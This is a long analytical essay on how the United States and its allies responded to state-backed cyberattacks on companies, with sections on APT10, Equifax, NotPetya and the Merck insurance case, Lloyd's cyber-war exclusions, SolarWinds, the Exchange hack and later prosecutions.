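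From about 2014, APT10 concentrated on managed service providers, which run other companies' computer systems remotely, so one break-in gave it a way into many companies. It planted malware disguised as legitimate files on a provider's computers and collected passwords. With an administrator's password, it could enter the networks of the provider's clients, including computers it had not yet infected. When it found useful files, it encrypted them and moved them to other computers belonging to the provider or its clients before sending them to its own machines. The FBI director, Christopher Wray, compared the method to stealing a maintenance supervisor's keys to hundreds of apartments, as quoted in Miller Politics' *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*. The campaign reached victims in at least 12 countries.

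The charges also covered an earlier campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. The victims included two NASA centres and the navy, from which the group allegedly took personal data on more than 100,000 people. Those navy records are much more like the OPM files than like SolarWorld's production costs, but prosecutors put them in the same case as the stolen business secrets.

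In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the thefts violated China's 2015 commitment. He pointed out that many companies targeted by Chinese hackers were in industries that Beijing had chosen to promote under its "Made in China 2025" plan. This is reasonable evidence of a commercial motive but not proof, because intelligence services would want to know about satellites and aircraft even without the plan. When officials announced the charges, they did not name any Chinese manufacturer that had received the stolen files.

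More governments supported the United States this time. The Justice Department's *Documents and Resources Related to December 20, 2018 Press Conference* (2018) records statements from Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. Four of these countries also had victims. Rosenstein argued that with so much detail and so many governments in agreement, China would find it difficult "to feign ignorance". The Chinese foreign ministry called the charges groundless and the prosecution "a serious violation of the basic norms of international relations". In 2020, the EU imposed sanctions over the same campaign against service providers, known as Operation Cloud Hopper.

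### Was Equifax commercial espionage?

In February 2020 the United States charged four members of the Chinese military with breaking into Equifax, an American credit reporting company, in 2017. They allegedly exploited a flaw in the software behind a website where people dispute errors in their credit records, and took the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million Americans.

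The charges included economic espionage. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had stolen trade secrets, namely Equifax's database designs and the data it had compiled. A Chinese credit company might have found the designs useful. But most of the harm came from the loss of personal records, which a foreign intelligence service could use to find officials in debt or check a suspected spy's identity. The case had no clear Chinese beneficiary like the nuclear company and the solar manufacturers in the 2014 case.

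Attorney General William Barr justified the charges partly by the theft of trade secrets. He acknowledged that the United States does not normally charge foreign soldiers and intelligence officers for their work abroad, but argued that it also could not tolerate the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data. He listed the OPM breach among China's earlier thefts of such data. Five years earlier, Clapper had expressed some admiration for that operation, and Hayden had said he would have done the same.

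The Equifax hack therefore fits the original distinction badly, and it probably did not break the 2015 promise, which concerned theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage. Barr's argument is better understood as a second rule, under which a foreign state may spy on officials but may not collect the records of half the population. Such a rule is defensible, since most of the people whose records were stolen from Equifax had no connection with the government. But the OPM files also covered millions of people, and it is unclear how many ordinary citizens a database must include before stealing it warrants charges. China denied the accusation, as it had in 2014, and said it was itself a victim of American hacking.

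Later cases went further beyond commercial theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged seven members of another group, APT31. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* lists economic espionage, foreign intelligence and the repression of China's critics abroad among the group's aims. In March 2025 the Justice Department (2025) charged 12 more Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and employees of a private hacking contractor. After these cases, a Chinese officer could no longer safely conclude, as he might have from the 2014 indictment, that Washington would prosecute him for stealing a company's secrets but not for ordinary spying.

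## Was NotPetya an act of war against the companies it hit?

NotPetya was a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017. Sony had angered a foreign government and SolarWorld had files that a foreign competitor could use, but most of NotPetya's victims had done nothing to attract Russia's attention beyond doing business in Ukraine. The program spread from the victims' offices in Ukraine to the rest of their networks. Governments had to decide how to respond to damage that Russia may not have intended. Insurers argued in court that the attack was a hostile act by a state, which would have freed them from paying the victims' claims.

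### How it spread

Merck, an American drug company, and other companies operating in Ukraine used accounting software called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the Ukrainian government. Before mid-April 2017, hackers broke into the software maker's systems and gained access to the source code and the servers that sent updates to customers. They put a backdoor, or hidden entrance, into the updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for new versions automatically, so it installed the compromised update without anyone at Merck making a mistake. The hackers could then send commands to customers' networks and collect information about them, disguising the traffic as routine update checks. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) describes these steps, drawing on Merck's own investigation.

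On 27 June the hackers released NotPetya, which spread on its own. It exploited a flaw in Windows, using a technique that had leaked from the NSA. It also collected passwords from infected computers, which let it log in to machines whose owners had fixed the flaw. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end.

NotPetya encrypted the data on each computer, made the machine unusable and demanded money for the key. Victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, but paying could not bring their files back. The code that identified each victim was random, so the hackers could not use it to work out the right key, and the attack was therefore sabotage disguised as extortion. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit Rosneft, the country's largest oil producer. Either the hackers could not control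 where the program spread, or they accepted the damage to Russian companies.

### What it cost

The published loss figures measure different things. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). FedEx told its shareholders that the disruption at TNT Express, its Dutch delivery subsidiary, cost about $400 million. Mondelez, an American food company, claimed more than $100 million from its insurer.

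Merck alleged the largest losses, more than $1.4 billion, in its insurance case, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage For Malware Claims* (2022). American prosecutors later put the combined losses of TNT, a Pennsylvania hospital group and "a large U.S. pharmaceutical manufacturer" at nearly $1 billion. If the manufacturer was Merck, as seems almost certain, it claimed more from its insurers than prosecutors counted for all three victims. Merck's policies covered business interruption as well as ruined data, and prosecutors may have used a narrower measure.

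The most common estimate of NotPetya's total damage worldwide, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, later confirmed it to the magazine *Wired*. In its public statement in 2018, the White House said only "billions of dollars". Axios cited an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. The largest known corporate losses were elsewhere, so that figure probably reflects the number of infections more than financial losses.

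### "Reckless and indiscriminate"

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, and the White House did so a few hours later. Other governments joined them, including Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. It also described the attack as "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences", as quoted in Government Executive's *White House Threatens 'Consequences' for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

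The Obama administration had objected to the coercion of Sony and to the commercial purpose of Chinese spying. The Trump administration objected mainly to how Russia carried out the NotPetya attack, using a weapon that spread far beyond Ukraine. A government could therefore take up a company's grievance even if the attackers had no interest in the company.

The White House described NotPetya as part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine and as evidence of Russia's involvement in "the ongoing conflict" there. On that description, the companies were bystanders to a conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The White House did not call NotPetya an armed attack on the United States, and the harm did not fit the usual tests for one very well, since the New Jersey judges noted that there was no evidence of injury or death.

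In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned five Russian organisations and 19 individuals, citing NotPetya among its reasons. The sanctions were also a response to Russia's interference in the 2016 election, and the GRU had been under American sanctions since December 2016. The penalty for NotPetya alone is therefore hard to determine, but it was probably small.

The European Union did not use its cyber sanctions until July 2020, a year after adopting the "significant effect" test, when it sanctioned six people and three organisations. One of the organisations was the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, or Unit 74455, which the EU blamed for NotPetya and for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The others had links to Operation Cloud Hopper, the WannaCry ransomware and an attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The sanctions could inconvenience individual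 officers, but the Russian military unit was unlikely to have much money in Europe to freeze.

### Military officers as criminals

American prosecutors had already charged GRU officers twice in 2018. In July a grand jury accused 12 officers of interfering in the 2016 election, mainly by stealing and leaking documents from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's campaign. In October another grand jury charged seven officers, including members of a team that travelled abroad to break into networks at close range, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. Their targets included anti-doping agencies, sports federations, a Swiss laboratory and the OPCW, according to the radio station WYSU (2018). The officers also targeted Westinghouse Electric, which Chinese officers had allegedly stolen from eight years earlier.

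Many of these victims were private or non-governmental bodies, but the foreign officers charged with attacking them were not engaged in commercial espionage, since they were not trying to help Russian businesses compete. The anti-doping agencies, for example, had exposed doping by Russian athletes.

In October 2020, more than three years after the NotPetya attack, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455. It alleged that four of them had written parts of the program. Another of the six, Anatoliy Kovalev, was already facing charges over the 2016 election. The indictment also covered blackouts in Ukraine, the hacking of Emmanuel Macron's party before the 2017 French election and an attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

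The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* describes how NotPetya disrupted an essential service in the United States. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group with two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites, lost access to patient histories and laboratory records. Systems for surgery, cardiology and radiology were down for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. The department called this a threat to public health and safety, but did not describe Merck's much larger financial loss that way.

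Even so, the officers faced ordinary criminal charges: conspiracy, wire fraud, identity theft and damaging computers. John Demers, the head of the department's national security division, treated the military unit as a criminal group. In his *Remarks By Assistant Attorney General For National Security John C. Demers*, he announced charges against "a conspiracy of Russian military intelligence officers". He used strong language in the department's press release, accusing Russia of using its cyber capabilities "maliciously or irresponsibly", but he was still describing crimes.

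### Merck and its insurers

Merck's insurers had a $1.4 billion incentive to call NotPetya an act of war. Merck's 26 "all risks" property policies covered any loss they did not specifically exclude, up to $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million, and they counted the corruption of computer data as physical damage. But they excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents, in peacetime or wartime.

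The insurers first cited this exclusion in March 2018, a month after the White House blamed the Russian military for the attack. In August, most of them refused to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. Merck disputed this, but the courts never had to decide whether Kroll was right.

The trial judge ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021 (Simpson Thacher dates the decision to January 2022). The judge found that no court had applied a war exclusion to similar facts. The insurers knew that states were carrying out cyberattacks, yet had kept virtually the same wording for many years, so the judge concluded that Merck "had every right to anticipate" that the exclusion covered only traditional warfare.

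Many insurers settled, and by the time of the appeal eight were still contesting about $699 million. They conceded that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that a "hostile" action was any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. The New Jersey Appellate Division rejected this argument on 1 May 2023. In New Jersey an insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly. The judges held that this exclusion required military action, so it did not cover an attack on a civilian software company and its civilian customers, even if a government was behind it.

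The judges supported this reading with older cases. Courts had applied war exclusions to a manufacturer's payments to veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide the American military used in Vietnam, and to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after a military flare drifted onto it. They had refused to apply one when hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner. In 1922 a court had also ruled that a collision between two ships in a wartime convoy was not a war loss, because bad navigation had caused it. The judges concluded that a loss had to be clearly connected to a war, or at least to a military action or objective.

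The judges' weakest claim was that NotPetya happened "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective". Russian-backed forces were fighting the Ukrainian army at the time, and the White House had tied the attack to that conflict. In *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, the law firm Kennedys had criticised the trial ruling and described NotPetya as an attack by Russia's military on Ukraine. The outcome depended on whether the relationship that mattered was the one between Russia and Ukraine, which the insurers could point to, or the one between an accounting software company and its customers, which the judges looked at.

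Four law professors and former government lawyers had urged the judges to also consider international law. They argued that "war" and "hostilities" mean armed force between states, and that the American government had been careful not to stretch these terms to cover cyberattacks. The judges instead decided the case on the wording and history of the exclusion, and declined to say which cyberattacks it might cover. Their ruling is good evidence of how a court will read an old insurance contract when the meaning is in doubt, but it does little to establish whether Russia committed an act of war.

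The insurers took the case to New Jersey's Supreme Court, where business groups led by the National Association of Manufacturers supported Merck in a *Brief of Amici Curiae*. Merck and the insurers settled in January 2024, before the court ruled. Mondelez had sued its insurer, Zurich, in Illinois over a similar exclusion, and settled in 2022 during the trial. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* puts Merck's settlement at $1.4 billion and Mondelez's at $100 million. Those figures match what the companies had claimed, and the parties did not publish their terms, so the insurers may have paid less.

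### The new exclusions at Lloyd's

Insurers have since rewritten the wording that failed them in New Jersey. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large risks, announced new requirements for standalone cyber policies from the end of March 2023. The policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impaired a state's security or its ability to function, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026).

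The most commonly used wording was a model clause called LMA5567, Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reported. One version appears in the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025). It excludes:

- losses arising "directly or indirectly" from a war, meaning an armed conflict with physical force between states, or a civil war, rebellion or similar conflict, whether or not anyone has declared it;
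- losses from a state's cyber operation that is part of a war or the immediate preparation for one;
- losses from a state's cyber operation that has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security, or on its functioning because of disruption to an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities.

Under the third exclusion, computers outside the badly affected country generally keep their cover.

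NotPetya would almost certainly not meet the third test in the United States. Merck lost a lot of money, but the country's health system kept working, and Heritage Valley served only one part of Pennsylvania. Simmons & Simmons considers the threshold high and distinguishes causing significant inconvenience from preventing a country from functioning.

An insurer would have a much better case for refusing to cover damage in Ukraine. NotPetya "crippled parts of Ukraine's infrastructure", according to Reuters' *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), and its victims there included government offices, banks and power companies. The clause does not specify how long the disruption must last, so Merck could still argue that Ukraine recovered too quickly. If Merck lost that argument, the third exclusion would remove cover for its server in Ukraine but not for the computers in New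 Jersey.

The first two exclusions are more dangerous for a company in Merck's position because they apply anywhere in the world. If an insurer proved that NotPetya was part of the war in Ukraine, Merck would lose its cover even in New Jersey. The insurer could quote the White House's statement about the conflict. Merck could reply that destroying an American drug company's files did not help the troops in eastern Ukraine, but the clause does not require the damage to have any military value.

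Some policies used to cover this situation through a type of clause that, as Lloyd's chief underwriting officer Rachel Turk explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* in May 2024, covered losses from wartime cyberattacks outside the countries at war. Since January 2025, Lloyd's has barred its syndicates from using that type in new or renewed policies, although they may still offer the cover separately. Another type replaces the impairment test with tests of whether a state responded with force, which none did after NotPetya, and whether the attack had a broad effect on infrastructure.

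When a government accuses another state of a cyberattack, it can also affect its own companies' insurance. Under the model clause, the insurer and the company may consider an official attribution by the government of the country where the damaged computers are. Under such a clause, Washington would have given Merck's insurers useful evidence by blaming Russia. But the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists several approved clauses with no rule on attribution, and several under which an attack that hits only the insured company does not trigger the impairment exclusion.

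Most state hacking of companies is unlikely to meet the impairment test. In August 2026 the United States charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian firm, with breaking into 144 American universities and at least 42 companies, often for the Revolutionary Guard Corps. Rosanes (2026) notes in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* that attacks on companies generally fall short of a "major detrimental impact" on a state. The same month, Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* reported that insurers were again writing cover for state-backed attacks.

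### The Nord Stream ruling

Simmons & Simmons wrote in March 2026 that the cyber exclusions were still largely untested. A London ruling later that year, over the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, may show how an English court would approach such exclusions. The pipelines' owner had claimed about €579 million, according to the firm's *War risks exclusions and causation* (2026), under policies that excluded damage "directly or indirectly" caused by war.

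The court sided with the insurers. The war between Russia and Ukraine only had to be a significant contributing cause of the damage, not the main one. The war met that test whether the saboteurs were Russian, Ukrainian or American, so the judge did not need to identify them, according to *Nord Stream AG v Lloyd's Insurance Company S.A*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 7KBW.

The Lloyd's model clause also excludes losses that arise "directly or indirectly" from a war. An English court that followed the Nord Stream ruling could therefore deny a claim over an attack like NotPetya without finding that the attack was itself an act of war. The insurer would first have to prove that a war existed. That was easy for September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it would have been harder for June 2017, when Russia still denied that its troops were fighting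 there.

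## Why did SolarWinds bring sanctions and the Exchange hack only condemnation?

In early 2021 the new Biden administration had two very large hacks to deal with. Russian spies had hidden a back door in software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security had broken into mail servers running Microsoft Exchange. In April the administration imposed sanctions on Russia, partly because of SolarWinds. In July it joined several allies in blaming China for the Exchange hack, but did not announce sanctions.

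### How the two hacks worked

SolarWinds sold a program called Orion, which companies and government departments used to manage their networks. Officers of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, added a back door to an Orion update before the company sent it out, so customers installed the back door themselves. NotPetya had also reached its victims through a software update, for an accounting program, but it destroyed files, whereas the SVR wanted to read them. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) said the SVR had gained the ability to spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. The SVR used that access on a small share of them. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) said the hackers infiltrated nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

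Exchange Server is Microsoft's email software, which many organisations run on their own machines. The hackers exploited flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. For much of January and February 2021, they seemed to be stealing email quietly from chosen targets. Shortly before Microsoft issued its fix, they began breaking into almost any Exchange server they could find, according to The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks*. The article put the number of servers hit at about 140,000. The FBI later counted more than 60,000 American organisations targeted and more than 12,700 breached.

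The hackers left web shells on many of these servers. A web shell is a small program that lets someone control a machine remotely. A company that installed Microsoft's fix closed the original hole but could still have a web shell on its server. The web shell exposed the company to China and also to criminals, who might find it and use it to install ransomware.

### The FBI's clean-up of private servers

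Microsoft and other firms released detection tools throughout March, and the FBI and CISA published a joint warning on 10 March. But hundreds of web shells were still running on American servers at the end of the month. In April the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed them from hundreds of computers under a court order.

FBI agents had changed files on private machines with a judge's permission instead of the owners' consent. The argument for doing so was that the owners had had weeks to act and that their servers could endanger others. The worry is that the government could later ask a court for permission to do more than delete a hacker's file from a company's server. The FBI kept this operation narrow by removing only the web shells, so the owners still had to deal with any other malicious software the hackers had installed.

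None of this punished China, but it shows how seriously officials took the hack. They also classed it as a "significant cyber incident" under Presidential Policy Directive 41 and, for the first time, brought private companies into the government's coordination group. The NSA found further flaws in Exchange and reported them to Microsoft instead of keeping them for its own use. A senior official called the contrast with China's behaviour "notable" in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021).

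### What the April sanctions were for

On 15 April 2021 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14024* (2021), which created new powers to sanction Russia. Like Obama's order after the Sony hack, it concerned one country's conduct in general. It covered hacking, election interference, corruption, the pursuit of dissidents abroad and threats to other countries' territory. The administration announced several other measures the same day, some of them unrelated to SolarWinds.

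| Measure | What it answered |
|---|---|
| Naming the SVR as the perpetrator | SolarWinds |
| Sanctions on six Russian technology companies | Support for Russian intelligence agencies' hacking, including SolarWinds |
| Limits on buying new Russian government debt | SolarWinds and election interference together |
| Expulsion of ten Russian officials from Washington | SolarWinds and election interference together |
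| Sanctions on 32 people and entities | Interference in the 2020 election and other disinformation |
| Sanctions on eight people and entities | Russia's occupation of Crimea |

The Treasury designated the six companies for operating in Russia's technology sector. It said they had supplied Russian intelligence agencies with expertise, tools and infrastructure, but under the new order it did not have to show that any of them had worked on SolarWinds.

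The debt limits could have hurt Russia the most. American banks already could not buy new Russian government bonds in dollars or other foreign currencies, but more than 80 per cent of the debt Russia issued was in roubles. From 14 June they could not buy new rouble bonds from the Russian central bank, finance ministry or national wealth fund either, though they could still buy them from other investors. Foreigners held about a quarter of this $185 billion market, and US officials expected the loss of American buyers to scare off others and raise Russia's borrowing costs, as similar measures had done before. The officials gave these figures in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).

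The law firm Mayer Brown (2021) described the new measures as a "modest expansion" of existing sanctions. Biden had called Vladimir Putin that week to warn him and propose a summit, and officials stressed that they did not want the dispute to escalate. They also said that parts of the response would "remain unseen", so the public list may understate what the United States did. FCW's *White House sanctions Russia over SolarWinds campaign, election interference* (2021) reports that Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called sanctions illegal and promised to respond in kind.

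### Was the United States punishing ordinary spying?

A reporter on the April call asked why SolarWinds deserved such a response when the United States and its allies also carried out cyber espionage. The question was fair. International law does not generally prohibit espionage in itself, and six years earlier James Clapper had expressed some admiration for the Chinese theft of government personnel files. The SVR had broken into federal agencies, which are normal targets for a foreign intelligence service.

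The official did not deny that SolarWinds was espionage, but gave three reasons for responding:

- The "broad scope and scale of the compromise" made it a concern for national security and public safety.
- An intruder can go from spying to disrupting a network "at the blink of an eye", faster than a defender can react, and Russia had a history of reckless behaviour in cyberspace.
- The hack placed "an undue burden on the mostly private-sector victims", who had to pay unusually high costs to deal with it.

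The official did not allege that the SVR had damaged any of the systems, so the argument about disruption rested on what Russia might do. NotPetya was a good reason to worry, since it had shown how much harm Russian hackers could do through a software update, but it was the work of the GRU, not the quieter SVR. Almost any spy who gets deep into a network could also disrupt it. If that possibility justifies sanctions, other countries could sanction the United States for much of what the NSA does.

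The arguments about scale and cost are harder to dismiss. To spy on about a hundred organisations, the SVR put a back door into thousands of others that it apparently had little interest in, and those customers still had to find out whether anyone had used it. A government could reasonably accept that foreign spies will break into its foreign ministry but object when they do it by tampering with a product that thousands of private companies rely on. Such a rule would limit how states spy, and American agencies could follow it without giving up espionage. But the administration never quite stated such a rule, and three months later it did not apply one to China.

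### The July statement on China

On 19 July the United States attributed the Exchange hack with high confidence to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) also accused the ministry of using criminal contractors who hacked for their own profit on the side. Some hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had demanded ransoms of millions of dollars from private companies.

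The European Union, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and NATO also issued statements, and officials pointed out that NATO had never before condemned Chinese hacking. But their statements differed. Britain's foreign secretary spoke of "systematic cyber sabotage" (Follain, Leonard and Mehrotra, 2021, *U.S. and global allies blame China for Microsoft Exchange hack attack*), although the White House called the operation espionage. NATO said only that its members "acknowledge" the statements blaming China, according to The China Project's *U.S. and allies accuse China of 'malicious cyber activity'*. The EU referred to hacking conducted from Chinese territory, without saying that the Chinese government did it.

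The Justice Department unsealed charges the same day against four hackers from the Ministry of State Security, but for a different campaign. They allegedly spent years breaking into foreign governments, universities and companies in at least a dozen countries, and tried to steal research on an Ebola vaccine. The charges made the day's announcement look more severe, but nobody yet faced public charges over the Exchange hack. *Microsoft Exchange hack caused by China, U.S. and allies say* (Tucker, 2021) reported no sanctions against the Chinese government.

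### Why China got off more lightly

All three official reasons for punishing Russia applied at least as well to the Exchange hack. The hackers compromised tens of thousands of systems and left back doors that criminals could use, and the White House described "significant remediation costs" for mostly private victims. The Trump administration had called NotPetya reckless and indiscriminate, which also describes the rush to break into Exchange servers in late February much better than it describes SolarWinds.

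On the eve of the July announcement, a reporter asked the administration why Russia had received a "strong penalty" and China only "naming and shaming." The official replied that no single action and no single country could change China's behaviour, so the administration had concentrated first on bringing allies along. It was not ruling out further steps. Biden gave a different reason when journalists asked why he was not punishing China further. "The investigation is not finished," he said, according to KTVZ's *US blames China for hacks, opening new front in cyber offensive*. Investigators may have had more to learn about the contractors, but they were already confident about who was behind the hack.

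The need for allied agreement probably shaped the July statement. Officials said they had spent months sharing evidence with other governments, and the cautious wording from NATO and the EU suggests that some members would have opposed anything stronger. The Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes This Attribution of Chinese Hacking Different* (2021) warned that differences between the partners could still weaken the response. But the United States could have acted in July without waiting for its allies, as it had in April. It imposed the April debt limits and designated the technology companies itself, and the EU, Australia and NATO expressed support.

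The breach of nine federal agencies may have made SolarWinds more urgent for the president, but government victims had not been enough to bring sanctions before. The Obama administration imposed none over the theft of government personnel files in 2015. When officials explained the SolarWinds sanctions, they emphasised the private victims.

Trade is a more plausible reason for caution. The United States did far more business with China than with Russia, and cutting American banks off from Chinese government debt would have risked much greater losses at home. The Soufan Center's *Operating in the Gray Zone* (2021) connected the lack of sanctions with many governments' wariness of China. No official gave this reason in public, unsurprisingly, since that would have told Beijing that its size protected it. But trade cannot explain everything. Freezing the assets of a few contract hackers would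 have cost American companies almost nothing. The EU, which also trades heavily with China, had already sanctioned Chinese targets over Operation Cloud Hopper, and the US Treasury later did the same after the Salt Typhoon hacks.

Habit and existing policy probably mattered most. The United States had been adding to its sanctions on Russia since the seizure of Crimea in 2014, so in April 2021 officials only had to extend measures that banks already knew how to follow. Defense One (2021) reported that Washington had relied largely on criminal charges against Chinese hackers and had not imposed sanctions on China for cyber activity. Washington chose not to, since Executive Order 13694 already allowed the Treasury to sanction hackers from any country.

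Biden was also going to respond to Russia's interference in the 2020 election anyway, and he put the response to SolarWinds in the same package. Without the interference, the debt limits and expulsions might have been smaller or might not have happened. Only the naming of the SVR and the sanctions on six companies were clearly for hacking alone. The public response to SolarWinds was therefore stronger than the response to Exchange, but by less than the headlines suggested.

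### The arrest of Xu Zewei

On 3 July 2025, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, in Milan over the Exchange hack, at the United States' request. A grand jury had secretly indicted him in November 2023, according to *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas.

Prosecutors allege that Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock and took orders from the Shanghai bureau of the Ministry of State Security. In February 2020 he allegedly told an officer there that he had broken into a Texas university, and three days later the officer told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to scientists researching COVID-19. About a year later, the Justice Department says, he used the Exchange flaws to get into a second Texas university, and he and others broke into an international law firm. They searched the firm's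 email for terms including "Chinese sources", "MSS" and "HongKong" and looked for information about American policymakers.

Those searches were for political intelligence, and a Chinese company could hardly have used the results to compete, so the United States could not easily claim that the theft broke China's 2015 promise about commercial secrets. Xu faces nine counts, including wire fraud, identity theft and damaging computers, and none requires prosecutors to prove he was helping a Chinese business. The most serious counts carry up to 20 years in prison each.

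Italy's courts took nine months to settle the extradition. WDEZ's *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities* (2026) reports that after a top court approved it in April 2026, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fabricating charges" and urged Italy not to become its accomplice. An arrest abroad therefore creates diplomatic friction for the country that makes it too, and not every government would have accepted that for an American case.

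Xu appeared in court in Houston on 27 April (Justice Department, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*). He pleaded not guilty. He says the police have the wrong man and that he was in Milan on holiday with his wife (The Hacker News, *Chinese Silk Typhoon Hacker Extradited*, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called it a rare case of a Chinese hacker appearing in an American court. No verdict had emerged by October. That month, the State Department offered $10 million for information on the whereabouts of his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, the director of another Shanghai technology company (Greig, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*, 2026).

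Both men are contractors, and the officers who allegedly gave them orders are not charged in the case. A contractor who runs a private business and takes holidays abroad has more to lose from an American indictment than an officer who stays in China.

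## Which attacks on companies drew punishment, and did it deter others?

SolarWinds and Exchange are among the similar attacks that the United States answered differently. Comparing them with Iran's attacks on American banks, China's penetration of telephone companies, and the wiping of a medical company's computers during a war can show whether destruction, the number of victims or something else explains the response.

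### Iran's attacks on American banks

Between 2011 and 2013, Iranian hackers flooded major American banks' computers with so much traffic that customers could not get through. Analysts at the time saw this as retaliation for sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme and for Stuxnet, a virus that had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plants. American officials concluded that Iran was responsible and the press reported it, but the US government made no public accusation, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against state-linked hackers.

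Prosecutors responded publicly in March 2016 by unsealing charges against seven Iranians who worked for two companies affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard Corps. The case also covered a break-in to the control systems of a dam in Rye, New York, according to The Cipher Brief. The Treasury added sanctions in September 2017, about four years after the attacks ended.

Hinck and Maurer think the charges were largely a response to the banks, which wanted the government to act publicly. Improving relations with Iran after the nuclear deal would have been a reason to keep quiet. In January 2016, as part of the negotiations with Tehran, Obama pardoned Nima Golestaneh, an Iranian who had pleaded guilty over the hacking of a Vermont engineering company. Washington announced the charges against seven other Iranians about two months later.

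### Salt Typhoon and the trade truce

The Salt Typhoon hackers spent years inside American and foreign telephone companies and got into the network of one American state's Army National Guard. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links them to China's Ministry of State Security. They appear to have been collecting information for intelligence and counter-intelligence, according to Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp's analysis of the EuRepoC data, *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*. By the standard James Clapper applied to the theft of government personnel files in 2015, this was ordinary spying.

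The United States punished the hack anyway. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, the Treasury sanctioned one Chinese company over it, Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, but not the ministry. The same day it sanctioned an alleged hacker, Yin Kecheng, over a separate breach of the Treasury's own network. The Trump administration later planned to sanction the ministry too, but halted those plans in December 2025 to avoid derailing a trade truce with China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce*.

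The administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on selling Chinese equipment to American data centres before a meeting between the two presidents planned for April 2026, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. In August 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that a congressional investigation had found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States. One carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, though this does not prove the carrier helped the hackers, since internet traffic crosses many companies' networks.

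Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* argued that halting the sanctions sent the wrong message to Beijing and to American allies that China was also hacking. A defender of the decision could reply that the truce was worth more to American companies than more sanctions on a spy agency with few assets in the United States.

### Stryker

On 11 March 2026, a cyberattack crippled the worldwide operations of Stryker, a Michigan company that makes medical and surgical equipment. Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest hub outside the United States, according to news reports cited by Krebs on Security (2026). Handala, a group with links to Iran's intelligence agencies, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems, taken 50 terabytes of data and shut offices in 79 countries. Handala seeks attention and so has reason to exaggerate these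 figures, which are quoted in AFP's *Iran hacking group claims attack on US medical company* (2026).

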